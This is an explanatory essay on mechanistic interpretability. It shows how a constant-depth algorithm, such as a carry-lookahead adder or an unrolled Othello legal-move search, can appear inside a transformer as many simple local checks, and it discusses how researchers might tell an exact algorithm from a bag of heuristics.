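# How a parallel circuit can carry out one precise algorithm while looking like unrelated local checks, and how to recognise it

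## The question and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but the network's computation develops as training adjusts millions or billions of unlabelled numerical weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this work with behavioural testing, which compares inputs with outputs on a finite set of examples and treats the network as a black box.

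Researchers hope to find algorithms inside neural networks, but it is not obvious what one would look like there. Othello-GPT, a network with eight layers and 25 million weights, is a much-studied case. Its makers trained it on random legal games of the board game Othello to predict which moves are legal next. In 2024, a team that analysed the network said its best guess was that it uses many independent rules of thumb rather than a single succinct algorithm. A commenter on the study replied that some of what the team saw may be an unavoidable side effect of fast parallel computation, and offered two thought experiments.

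Suppose someone takes a fast textbook circuit for adding binary numbers, one that needs the same number of steps however long the numbers are, and builds it into a neural network. Anyone who inspects the neurons one at a time will find simple Boolean operations such as AND and OR, and nothing that looks like addition. Or suppose someone writes an ordinary program that finds legal moves in a board game, using a few nested loops over squares and directions. The processor that runs it performs a long series of small tests, and without the source code, an observer could detect the loops only from the order of the tests. On parallel hardware the tests all happen at once, so there is no order to observe, and an observer could easily mistake the same program for a mass of unrelated computations.

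As a remedy, the commenter proposed asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of tests. None of this shows that Othello-GPT contains such an algorithm, but it does mean that seeing only small, separate tests in the neurons is weak evidence against one.

### Neurons as logic gates

A neuron in an artificial neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

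If the inputs are all 0 or 1, a neuron of this kind can act as a logic gate. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use the fact that ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁ AND x₂. A three-input AND needs weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a bias of −2:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

The neuron fires only when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold of 2. With all three inputs on, the sum is 3 and the output is 1. With two or fewer on, the output is 0. Lowering the threshold to 0 gives an OR, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) is positive when any input is on. The output is 2 or 3 when several inputs are on, but subtracting a second neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), brings it back to 1. A negative weight implements NOT, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) fires only when x₁ and x₂ are on and x₃ is off.

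In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and one of the player's own discs already on the board. Let x₁ mean "D3 is empty", x₂ "D4 holds an opposing disc" and x₃ "D5 holds one of the player's own discs". The three-input AND is then true exactly when D3 is legal because of the line from D3 to D5.

Trained networks rarely have a separate neuron for each check. Computing the AND of every pair among 100 inputs would take 4,950 neurons at one neuron per pair. Hänni and colleagues proved that far fewer are enough when the number of inputs is large and only a few are on at once. Each neuron tests whether at least two inputs in a random subset are on, and averaging the neurons whose subsets contain a given pair closely approximates that pair's AND. The network still carries out every check, but no single neuron corresponds to one. Researchers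 call this superposition, meaning that a network holds more features than it has neurons and spreads each feature over several of them.

### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are moves in Othello-GPT and words or pieces of words in a language model. At each position in the sequence, the network holds a vector, a list of numbers that starts as a code for the token. Each layer adds its results to this vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

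Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for every position it computes a set of weights over the available positions, takes the weighted average of what they hold (after a linear transformation), and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a block of neurons like those above. It works on each position separately, with the same weights at every position. If h is the residual stream on entering a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

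h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention and MLP parts only add to the residual stream. As Barez and colleagues explain, the stream after any layer is therefore the original input code plus the sum of everything those parts have added so far. An MLP's output is also a sum, in which each neuron contributes its own fixed vector, scaled by how strongly it fires.

After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at a position into one score (a "logit") for each possible next token. The D3 neuron from the example could raise the score for D3. Neurons that detect other lines ending at D3 could do the same, and their combined additions would act as a rough OR over all of these lines. A transformer can therefore easily spread one decision over many neurons.

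### Why the number of steps is fixed

All the neurons in an MLP block compute at the same time, so an operation that needs another's result has to be in a later block. Attention doesn't remove this constraint, because in each layer it can read only what the other positions held at the end of the previous layer. The number of layers, which the designers choose before training, therefore limits the longest chain of dependent steps. A longer input adds positions and parallel work, but no layers. An Othello game can run to 60 moves, so a model with eight layers cannot replay it by updating the board one move at a time.

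Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this intuition into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that transformers with limited numerical precision can compute only what constant-depth threshold circuits can compute. These circuits are built from gates that count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number (AND, OR and NOT are special cases). Constant depth means that the circuit may get wider as the input grows, but its longest path from input to output stays the same length. The tradeoff is that the design that makes transformers fast to train on parallel hardware also limits how much they can compute in sequence. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it does not rule out a particular network solving a hard problem on short inputs.

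The number of steps depends on what counts as a step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations on at most two numbers. By that measure, the number of steps in attention grows slowly with the length of the text, because adding up T numbers in pairs takes about log₂ T rounds. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the paper calculates an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log₂ T steps for a text of T tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to a bound of more than 11,000, so treating the number as fixed introduces little error.

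There are two well-known ways to give a transformer more steps. One is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate results as text and takes them in again as input. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), T such written steps are enough for a constant-depth transformer to simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates. The other is a looped transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly before it emits a token, as in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026). Othello-GPT uses neither, so it makes each prediction in one pass through its eight layers.

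A loop in a program must therefore take some other form inside such a network. The direct method is unrolling, which writes out each pass of the loop as a separate piece of circuit. If the passes are independent, as when a program tests each square for legality, all the pieces can sit in the same layer. But if each pass needs the result of the one before, like the carry in schoolbook addition, unrolling alone makes the circuit too deep, and the computation has to be restructured first.

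### Algorithms, heuristics and local checks

In the ordinary sense, an algorithm is a finite description of steps that gives the right answer for every input of some kind. Read loosely, this definition covers every network that gets its task right, because a network's weights are themselves a finite list of instructions. The question about Othello-GPT would then be trivial. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) raises this problem and answers it with a condition on length. A program P admits an "f-succinct algorithm" if it implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where f grows more slowly than its argument. In other words, there must be a description of what the program does that is much shorter than the program. The definition leaves the choice of f open, so it does not fix how short the description must be.

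A local check is a simple test on a small part of the input, like the D3 neuron. A heuristic is a rule that covers some cases and is often but not always right. A check can be exact however local it is, though the two terms are easy to confuse. Whenever the D3 neuron fires, D3 is legal. The check "D3 has an occupied neighbour" is just as local but is only a heuristic, because every legal square has an occupied neighbour and so do many illegal ones.

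*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the common phrase "bag of heuristics" for the way language models do arithmetic, and contrasts it with both a robust algorithm and plain memorisation. One neuron it describes fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, so it slightly promotes 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Strictly, a bag of heuristics is a set of heuristics whose summed votes give the output and which no shorter rule generates. The last condition is the contentious one, and finding that the neurons are simple does not establish it.

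Arguments on this topic tend to run three questions together:

- Is the network correct, on all inputs or only on most?
- Are its parts simple?
- Do the parts follow from one rule?

The answers to these three questions can differ for the same circuit. A circuit that stores the telephone numbers of 10,000 people is correct and has only simple parts, yet no rule produces the numbers. A legal-move network that lacks a tenth of the necessary checks will make mistakes, though every check it does have may come from the same rule. For the commenter's adder, all three answers are yes. So neither a circuit's accuracy nor the simplicity of its neurons is enough to establish whether it follows one rule.

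Knowing whether a network carries out an exact algorithm helps researchers predict what it will do on untested inputs. Two 64-bit numbers can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different pairs, and a test set can cover only a tiny fraction of them. If researchers can show that a network's checks are the ones an addition rule requires, and that none is missing, they know what it will do on the remaining pairs. They can't be sure of this if the network uses a bag of heuristics. Each heuristic has its own range, and good results on the tested cases are weak evidence about an input on which several heuristics happen to fail together.

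### Probes, ablation and patching

Most of the evidence about trained networks comes from three techniques. All three work on activations, the numbers that a network's components produce on a given input.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity, such as the state of a square, from a network's activations without changing the network. The name comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the information may still be present when a probe fails.

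Ablation means switching off a component to see how the output changes. Two common ways to do this are to replace the component's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*).

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them determine the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a language model on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting some activations with those from "The Louvre is in", and checking which replacements shift the answer from Rome towards Paris.

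The results of these experiments depend on the gates involved. Suppose a component C computes A AND B, and both are on in the original run. Spoiling either one changes C, so both appear important. If C computes A OR B instead, spoiling one of them changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep C on, and an experimenter who tests components one at a time will wrongly dismiss both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the reverse experiment here, which starts from a run in which everything is spoiled and restores one component at a time. This finds both inputs of the OR but misses both inputs of the AND. The OR case matters for Othello because several lines can make the same move legal at once, so removing a working check may leave the prediction almost unchanged.

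## How a constant-depth adder turns one rule into many gates

Schoolbook addition works from right to left, and each column needs the carry from the column before it. In binary, call the two digits in column i aᵢ and bᵢ, with column 0 on the right, and call the carry into that column cᵢ. The sum has a 1 in column i when an odd number of these three are 1:

sᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ XOR cᵢ

Each column sends a carry to the column on its left when at least two of its three bits (the two input bits and the incoming carry) are 1. No carry enters column 0, so c₀ = 0. The last carry becomes the extra top digit of the answer.

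A circuit that follows this method, called a ripple-carry adder, is small but slow. A carry has to pass through about two gates per column, and Sinclair's *Carry Lookahead* puts the delay of a 32-bit version at about 64 gates in a row, too many for a network with eight layers. But the carries are the only obstacle, as Viola and Nethaji (2009) point out in *Arithmetic in Log-Depth Circuits*. Given all the carries, each digit of the sum takes a few gates, and the circuit can compute all the digits at once. It still needs a way to compute every carry directly from the input digits.

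### Every carry at once

A column can produce a carry in two ways. If both of its digits are 1, it generates a carry whatever comes in from the right. If at least one digit is 1, it propagates, meaning that a carry that comes in also goes out. *Fast Addition*, a set of course notes, derives the standard formula from these two cases:

gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ

pᵢ = aᵢ OR bᵢ

cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ)

This is still sequential, because cᵢ₊₁ depends on cᵢ. But cᵢ has a formula of the same form, and substituting it, then doing the same for the carry before, eventually leaves only g's and p's on the right-hand side. For 4-bit numbers the result is:

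c₁ = g₀

c₂ = g₁ OR (g₀ AND p₁)

c₃ = g₂ OR (g₁ AND p₂) OR (g₀ AND p₁ AND p₂)

c₄ = g₃ OR (g₂ AND p₃) OR (g₁ AND p₂ AND p₃) OR (g₀ AND p₁ AND p₂ AND p₃)

All four lines follow one rule: the carry into column i is 1 exactly when some lower column j generates a carry and every column between j and i propagates it. Engineers call a circuit built this way a carry-lookahead adder.

Each term covers one choice of i and j. The four carries have 1, 2, 3 and 4 terms, or 10 in all. A lone g counts as a term because it is itself an AND of two digits. Adding n-bit numbers takes n(n+1)/2 terms, so 8 bits need 36 and 32 bits need 528.

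Take 0111 + 0001, which is 7 + 1. The first gates produce these values:

| Column | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

 

Only column 0 generates a carry, so the six terms that start in columns 1 to 3 all stay off. The other four start in column 0, and three of them fire:

- g₀ fires, so c₁ = 1.
- g₀ AND p₁ fires, so c₂ = 1.
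- g₀ AND p₁ AND p₂ fires, so c₃ = 1.

The fourth, g₀ AND p₁ AND p₂ AND p₃, stays off because column 3 has no 1 to pass the carry on, so c₄ = 0. The XOR gates then give 0, 0, 0 and 1 for columns 0 to 3, and the answer is 01000, or 8.

### Depth and gate count

The lookahead adder has four layers, however long the numbers are. The first computes every g, every p and every aᵢ XOR bᵢ. The second computes the AND terms, the third ORs them together to get the carries, and the fourth XORs each aᵢ XOR bᵢ with the carry into that position to get the sum.

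A constant-depth adder needs more gates than a ripple-carry adder. Reineke, in *Arithmetic Circuits Adders*, counts two gates for a half adder, which adds two bits. Two half adders and an OR gate make a full adder, which also takes in a carry, so an n-bit ripple-carry adder needs 5n − 3 gates. A lookahead adder needs n(n−1)/2 more, one for every term that contains a p.

| Bits | AND terms | Gates, ripple-carry | Gates, lookahead | Depth, ripple-carry | Depth, lookahead |
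|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 17 | 23 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 36 | 37 | 65 | 15 | 4 |
| 32 | 528 | 157 | 653 | 63 | 4 |

The low depth depends on gates with many inputs. The longest term of the 32-bit adder, for example, is an AND of 32 values. Electronic gates usually take only a few inputs, so chip designers arrange them in trees, whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. Sinclair gives about 10 gate delays for 32 bits. An artificial neuron can add up thousands of inputs, so the constant-depth design suits a neural network better than a chip.

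### One term as a neuron

If an earlier layer supplies the g's and p's, a single neuron can compute the term g₀ AND p₁ AND p₂:

ReLU(g₀ + p₁ + p₂ − 2)

An observer who sees only this neuron would see it fire when both numbers are odd and each of the next two columns contains at least one 1. It fires for 7 + 1 and 3 + 5 but not for 4 + 4, although all three sums carry into column 3. Of the 64 possible pairs of 3-bit numbers, 28 produce that carry, and the neuron fires for 9 of them.

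The neuron is part of an exact adder, but the observer could reasonably describe it as a rule of thumb for large sums that catches about a third of the cases. Nothing in it resembles a carry moving from column to column. Ablation would make it look even less important. For 7 + 7, all three terms of c₃ fire, so switching off this neuron changes nothing, and the carry depends on it alone for only 4 of the 64 pairs.

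### What happens to the loops

*Implementing the Brent-Kung addition circuit in hardware* shows where the algorithm went.

A 2025 blog post uses three nested loops to describe the adder in a chip-design language. The outer loop goes through the carries, the middle one through the lower columns where a carry could start, and the inner one through the columns between. For 100-bit numbers, these few lines of code produce almost 5,000 terms. The loops run only once, when the design software lays out the circuit, so the finished adder contains the terms but no loops.

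The order of the steps also disappears, because the AND terms all settle together. But the terms still share a form. "g₀ AND p₁ AND p₂" and "g₁ AND p₂ AND p₃" are the same check, one column apart. A check with its position left blank is a template, and filling in different positions yields many checks. The 4-bit adder has four templates, with zero, one, two and three p's, which yield 4, 3, 2 and 1 terms. The templates differ only in length, and the rule "some column generates and all columns between propagate" covers them all. This is why logicians can express the adder for every input size as one formula.

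### Long terms are rarely needed

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce errors on examples, so a term can develop only if its absence causes errors, whereas design software can write out every term.

With random bits, a column generates a carry with probability 1/4 and propagates one with probability 3/4, so a term with k propagates fires with probability (1/4)(3/4)ᵏ. The carry depends on the term less often than this, because any column along the way with two 1s generates its own carry and makes a shorter term fire too. For a term that starts in column 0, the carry depends on that term alone only if every later column in it has exactly one 1, which has probability (1/4)(1/2)ᵏ.

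| Propagates in the term | Term fires | Carry depends on it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 9.5 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 1 in 71 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 31 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 8.6 billion |

A training set of a billion random sums would probably contain no example that needs the longest term. Computer designers have studied carry chains since 1946, because their length determines how long some adders take. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) gives the average length of the longest chain in a random n-bit sum as about log₂ n − 0.67 columns, including the one that generates the carry, which is a little over four columns for 32 bits.

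A 32-bit adder that keeps only the terms with at most 10 propagates lacks 231 of the exact adder's 528 terms, yet it gets about 99.7% of random sums right. It makes an error only when one column generates a carry and each of the next 11 columns has exactly one 1. Such a run can start in 21 places, each with a probability of 1 in 8,192. The truncated adder correctly computes 2,047 + 1 = 2,048, but its answer to 4,095 + 1 is 0. Someone who tested it on random sums and then found that error might well call it a heuristic, though every term in it comes from the exact rule.

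Decimal digits make long terms rarer still. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and generate a carry, and 10 add up to exactly 9 and pass on any carry they receive. A carry starts in a given column and crosses the next k columns with probability 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ, or about 1 in 2,200 for k = 3. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) calculates that a shortcut rule that uses only the w columns to the right lacks the information it needs with probability 10⁻ʷ.

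Their experiments show how well an ordinary test can hide the gap. They trained small transformers on 32-digit sums, using models that fill in the answer one digit at a time in any order. A model trained with extra weight on the digits it already predicted well got 99.9% of ordinary sums right, but only 2.6% of sums with at least 28 consecutive columns that each add up to 9. With standard training, the same architecture got 99.2% of these hard sums right, so the rarity of long chains does not by itself prevent a model from handling them. However, these models make many passes per answer, unlike a single-pass network.

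Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds 5-digit numbers. They estimate that learning to pass a carry through a column that sums to 9 lowers the training error by about 5%, compared with 50% for learning to add digits without carries. Their model handled 45 + 55 but was unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry has to cross two such columns. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) followed up with two- and three-layer networks in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. Their early models also failed on long carry chains. After they added more of these rare cases to the training data, 29 of their 46 models made fewer than 10 errors in a million questions. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) similarly skews its multiplication training data towards examples with many carries.

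An apparent counterexample comes from *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), where small models trained on random numbers of up to three digits remained generally accurate on sums in which every column carries. But the paper's example, 999 + 999, needs no propagation, because every column generates its own carry. In numbers this short, a carry can cross at most two columns, which happens often enough in random data for a model to learn it.

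*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses the word "heuristic" for what could be a truncated rule. It proposes that language models predict the first digit of a sum such as 147 + 255 from the hundreds and tens columns only. The model adds a carry if the tens digits add up to 10 or more, and doesn't if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to 9, it guesses. This is the lookahead rule without any of the terms that contain a propagate. As the proposal predicts, Mistral-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024) made most of their first-digit errors where the tens digits added up to 9.

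The match in overall accuracy is weaker evidence. The paper predicts 97.4% by treating all 19 possible digit sums as equally likely, but a sum of 9 is the most common, and the prediction for random digits is about 95%. The two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, a range that includes both figures.

Errors near 9 do not always mean that part of the rule is missing. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading 2025 models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carries wrongly added where a column totalled 9 or wrongly omitted where it totalled 10. These errors looked independent, with the same chance of failure at each such column, and could come from noise in a complete rule as easily as from a gap in an incomplete one.

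### The same carries from weighted sums

An exact adder does not need generate and propagate gates at all. The digits to the right of column i form two smaller numbers, and the carry into column i is 1 exactly when those numbers add up to at least 2ⁱ. A proof in *Addition is exponentially harder than counting for shallow monotone circuits* (2015) uses the same fact for sums of many numbers. One threshold unit can therefore compute each carry. For column 3, it tests whether

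(a₀ + b₀) + 2(a₁ + b₁) + 4(a₂ + b₂) ≥ 8

For 0111 + 0001, the four units compute totals of 2, 4, 8 and 8 and compare them with 2, 4, 8 and 16. The first three fire, just as c₁, c₂ and c₃ did in the lookahead adder.

Two ReLU neurons can replace each threshold unit. If T is the total for column 3, ReLU(T − 7) − ReLU(T − 8) is 0 for totals up to 7 and 1 from 8 upwards. Each digit of the answer is then just a weighted sum, sᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ − 2cᵢ₊₁. A 32-bit adder built this way has 32 threshold units, or 64 ReLU neurons, instead of 528 AND terms.

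An observer would find neurons whose weights double from column to column and would probably call them size detectors. Someone looking for logic gates, as in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, would find none.

Each of these units fires on just under half of all random inputs. Long chains require precision because a carry that crosses many columns leaves the total very close to the threshold. For 4,095 + 1, the total is 4,096, which is exactly the threshold. A unit that ignores the smallest weight would miss this carry, and so does the truncated lookahead adder, so we can't tell which design a network uses from its errors on long chains.

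The weights also become very large. The last carry of a 32-bit adder needs weights from 1 to 2³¹, about 2.1 billion. Siu and Bruck, in *Neural Computing with Small Weights*, proved that a single unit can compare two n-bit numbers only if its weights grow exponentially with n. Computing a carry is the same problem with the bits of one number flipped, so the limit applies to carries too. They also proved that two layers of units with small weights are enough for addition, but did not give an explicit circuit.

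*Explicit Constructions of Depth-2 Majority Circuits for Comparison and Addition*, by Alon and Bruck, gives a circuit for addition in which every weight is 1 or −1. Its formula still checks for a column that generates a carry and a run of columns that pass it on, but it tests the run by adding up parity checks. Each check depends on whether an odd or even number of columns in some subset have two equal digits. If every column in the run has exactly one 1, all the checks agree; otherwise they almost cancel out. For 32-bit numbers, the construction uses about four million checks for a single run. Each subset looks random on its own, but a short formula based on square numbers in modular arithmetic generates them all.

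## How a legal-move program becomes 1,036 separate checks

Unlike addition, which has to be restructured first, the search for legal moves on an Othello board can be made to run in a few layers just by unrolling its loops, because its tests do not depend on one another.

### The rule and the program

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Letters name the columns and numbers the rows, so G1 is the seventh square of the first row. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, every move must "outflank" at least one opposing disc, so a move to an empty square is legal if, in at least one of the eight directions, an unbroken run of opposing discs starts right next to the square and ends at one of the player's own discs. All the outflanked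 discs then change colour. A player with no legal move must pass.

Three nested loops can find every legal move:

```
for each of the 64 squares s:
    for each of the 8 directions d:
        for each run length m from 1 to 6:
            if s is empty
            and the next m squares in direction d hold opposing discs
            and the square after them holds one of the player's own:
                mark s as legal
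```

A run can be at most six discs long because an eight-square line must also hold the new disc and the player's disc at the far end.

The loops go through 64 × 8 × 6 = 3,072 combinations. About two thirds of these run off the edge of the board, so whoever builds the circuit can leave them out. Each of the other 1,036 becomes one check, such as:

G1 is empty AND F1 is opposing AND E1 is opposing AND D1 is own

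A single neuron can compute this by adding the four conditions and subtracting 3. A check for a run of m discs reads m + 2 squares, which is at most eight of the 64. A second layer then ORs all the checks for each square. On the opening board, only four checks are true for Black, and they make C4, D3, E6 and F5 legal.

Engineers have built this circuit in hardware. *6.2050 Final Report* (Spears, Liu and Davis) describes an Othello-playing machine that tests every distance in every direction from every square at once, then ORs the results for each square. It finds all the legal moves and sorts them by priority within one tick of a 74 MHz clock. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons in the trained network as ORs of ANDs, the same form as the hardware circuit.

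### Counting the checks

The total of 1,036 comes from counting, for each direction and run length m, the starting squares that have at least m + 1 more squares in that direction. For a run to the right, 7 − m squares in each of the eight rows qualify, which makes 8(7 − m). A diagonal run needs the same room both sideways and vertically, so (7 − m)² squares qualify. With four straight and four diagonal directions, each run length m has 32(7 − m) straight checks and 4(7 − m)² diagonal ones.

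| Run length m | Straight checks | Diagonal checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 144 | 336 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 192 |
| 4 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| 5 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 672 | 364 | 1,036 |

Counting square by square gives the same total and shows how evenly the checks are spread.

| Squares | Number of squares | Checks per square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
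| Corners | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Rest of the edge | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Second ring | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Third ring | 12 | 17 | 204 |
| Centre | 4 | 19 | 76 |

The 76 checks for the centre squares can never be true. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) point out in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that these squares start full, and a full square never becomes empty again. That leaves 960 checks that can matter.

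The count also depends on describing discs as "own" and "opposing". A circuit that used black and white instead would need two versions of every check, one for each player.

G1 is an edge square, so it has 16 checks. In the table, the squares before each arrow hold opposing discs and the square after it holds one of the player's own. G1 must be empty for every check.

| Run length | Along row 1 | Down column G | Along the diagonal |
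|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 → E1 | G2 → G3 | F2 → E3 |
| 2 | F1, E1 → D1 | G2, G3 → G4 | F2, E3 → D4 |
| 3 | F1 to D1 → C1 | G2 to G4 → G5 | F2 to D4 → C5 |
| 4 | F1 to C1 → B1 | G2 to G5 → G6 | F2 to C5 → B6 |
| 5 | F1 to B1 → A1 | G2 to G6 → G7 | F2 to B6 → A7 |
| 6 | – | G2 to G7 → G8 | – |

The other five directions have no checks, because each has at most one square before the edge of the board. In each column of the table, only one check can be true at a time, since a run of opposing discs has only one end. So at most three of the 16 checks can be true at once.

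The team that studied Othello-GPT in 2024 also counted 1,036 patterns, and found neurons that detect many of them.

### From 1,036 checks to 12 templates

The checks "G1 is empty, F1 is opposing, E1 is own" and "G2 is empty, F2 is opposing, E2 is own" come from the same template, in which an empty square has an opposing disc to its left, followed by one of the player's own discs. Each combination of direction and run length has one template, so 8 × 6 = 48 templates generate all 1,036 checks.

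Rotating or reflecting the board turns any straight direction into any other, and any diagonal into any other. If templates that differ only by a rotation or reflection count as one, 12 remain, one straight and one diagonal for each of the six run lengths. The three loops cover all 12.

Most of the compression comes from sliding templates across the board. Rotations and reflections alone would still leave 140 different checks, because they put most checks into groups of eight and the 84 checks on the two longest diagonals into groups of four.

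Some templates have many more copies than others. The straight template with one opposing disc fits in 48 places in each direction, while the diagonal template with six fits in only one, from corner to corner. An observer who found this corner-to-corner check in a network would have no second copy to compare it with, and only the shorter diagonal checks would suggest that it belongs to a series.

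Nothing in a transformer's design makes it reuse a template. Lee and colleagues note that Othello-GPT starts with no information about the rules, or even that there is a board. Its input codes do not indicate that F1 is next to G1, and each neuron has its own weights. Any matching checks at different squares must therefore have developed in training.

### The same form as the carry rule

The rule for legal moves has nearly the same logical form as the rule for carries. In both, a signal starts in one cell, and every cell between there and the target must pass it on.

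| | Carry into a column | Legal move to a square |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the signal | A column with two 1s | One of the player's own discs |
| Passes it on | A column with exactly one 1 | An opposing disc |
| Stops it | A column with two 0s | An empty square |
| Direction | Right to left | Any of eight |
| Extra conditions | None | At least one opposing disc in between, and an empty target |

Along one row in one direction, there are 6 checks with one opposing disc, 5 with two, and so on down to 1 with six, for a total of 21. A 6-bit lookahead adder also has 21 carry terms, with the same breakdown: 6 with no propagates, 5 with one, and so on. The whole board has 38 lines of at least three squares, and counting the checks on each line the same way, in both directions, gives all 1,036.

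Game programmers already use this resemblance. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kogge-Stone Algorithm* describes a method that Steffan Westcott introduced in 2002 for finding the squares that rooks, bishops and queens attack. The method uses the design of a fast hardware adder, with the pieces as generators and the empty squares as propagators. Three rounds of shifting and combining, with steps of one, two and four squares, cover the whole board. The wiki's *Othello* page suggests the same approach for Othello, with the player's own discs as generators, opposing discs as propagators, and a final step that keeps only the empty squares.

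An ordinary addition can even do the work. Delorme (2012), in *New edax 4.3.alpha1 source code available on google-code*, announced an update to the Othello program Edax, and Stéphane Nicolet replied with a short piece of code for moves to H1. It stores the first row as a binary number, with A1 as the lowest digit and H1 as the highest. It then shifts the player's own discs one square towards H1 and adds them to the opposing discs. Suppose the player has a disc on D1, and the opponent has discs on E1, F1 and G1:

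| | H1 | G1 | F1 | E1 | D1 | C1 | B1 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing discs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own discs, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two 1s at E1 generate a carry, F1 and G1 pass it on, and it arrives at H1, so the move is legal. In decimal, the sum is 112 + 16 = 128. If F1 were empty, the carry would stop there and H1 would stay at 0.

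This also means that a network could follow the rule without containing any of the 1,036 checks. In Nicolet's sum, a carry reaches H1 exactly when the total is at least 128. A single threshold unit can test this if its weights double from square to square. If the unit also takes the input "H1 is empty" with a weight of 128, and its threshold is raised to 256, it computes the whole rule for that direction. This unit replaces six checks, and 336 units would cover every square and direction.

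### Working out the board from the moves

All these designs assume the circuit already has the board. Othello-GPT receives only the list of moves so far, and turning that list into a board is the harder part of the task.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides the rules into three requirements: the square must be empty, the move must outflank, and it must be the player's turn. The first is easy to check from a list of moves. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied if it is one of the centre squares or appears in the list. Turns are almost as easy, because the players alternate unless one has to pass. But the list does not record passes, and detecting one requires knowing which moves were legal at the time.

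The colours of the discs are much harder to work out, because they keep changing and the effect of each move depends on the earlier ones. In the World Othello Federation's sample game, Black opens with C4, which turns the white disc on D4 black. White answers with C3, which turns that disc white again, even though neither player has played on D4. If Black had opened with E6 instead, the disc on D4 would have stayed white and C3 would have been illegal.

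Updating the board after one move is no harder than finding the legal moves. Spears and colleagues use the same kind of pattern check to find the discs that a move turns over, and their circuit does this in one clock tick. But a program that follows a whole game must repeat the update in an outer loop, with each pass starting from the board the previous pass produced. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it cannot unroll that loop over a game of up to 60 moves.

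Addition avoids such a chain because any stretch of columns, however long, can only produce a carry, pass on an incoming one, or stop it. A circuit can therefore record which of the three a stretch does without knowing whether a carry comes in from the right. A series of Othello moves has no obvious short summary like this, because its effect depends on the colours of many discs at the start.

Research on chess suggests that this kind of tracking can be hard. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that working out a chess position from a list of moves is NC¹-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve such problems for inputs of every length,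 according to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026).

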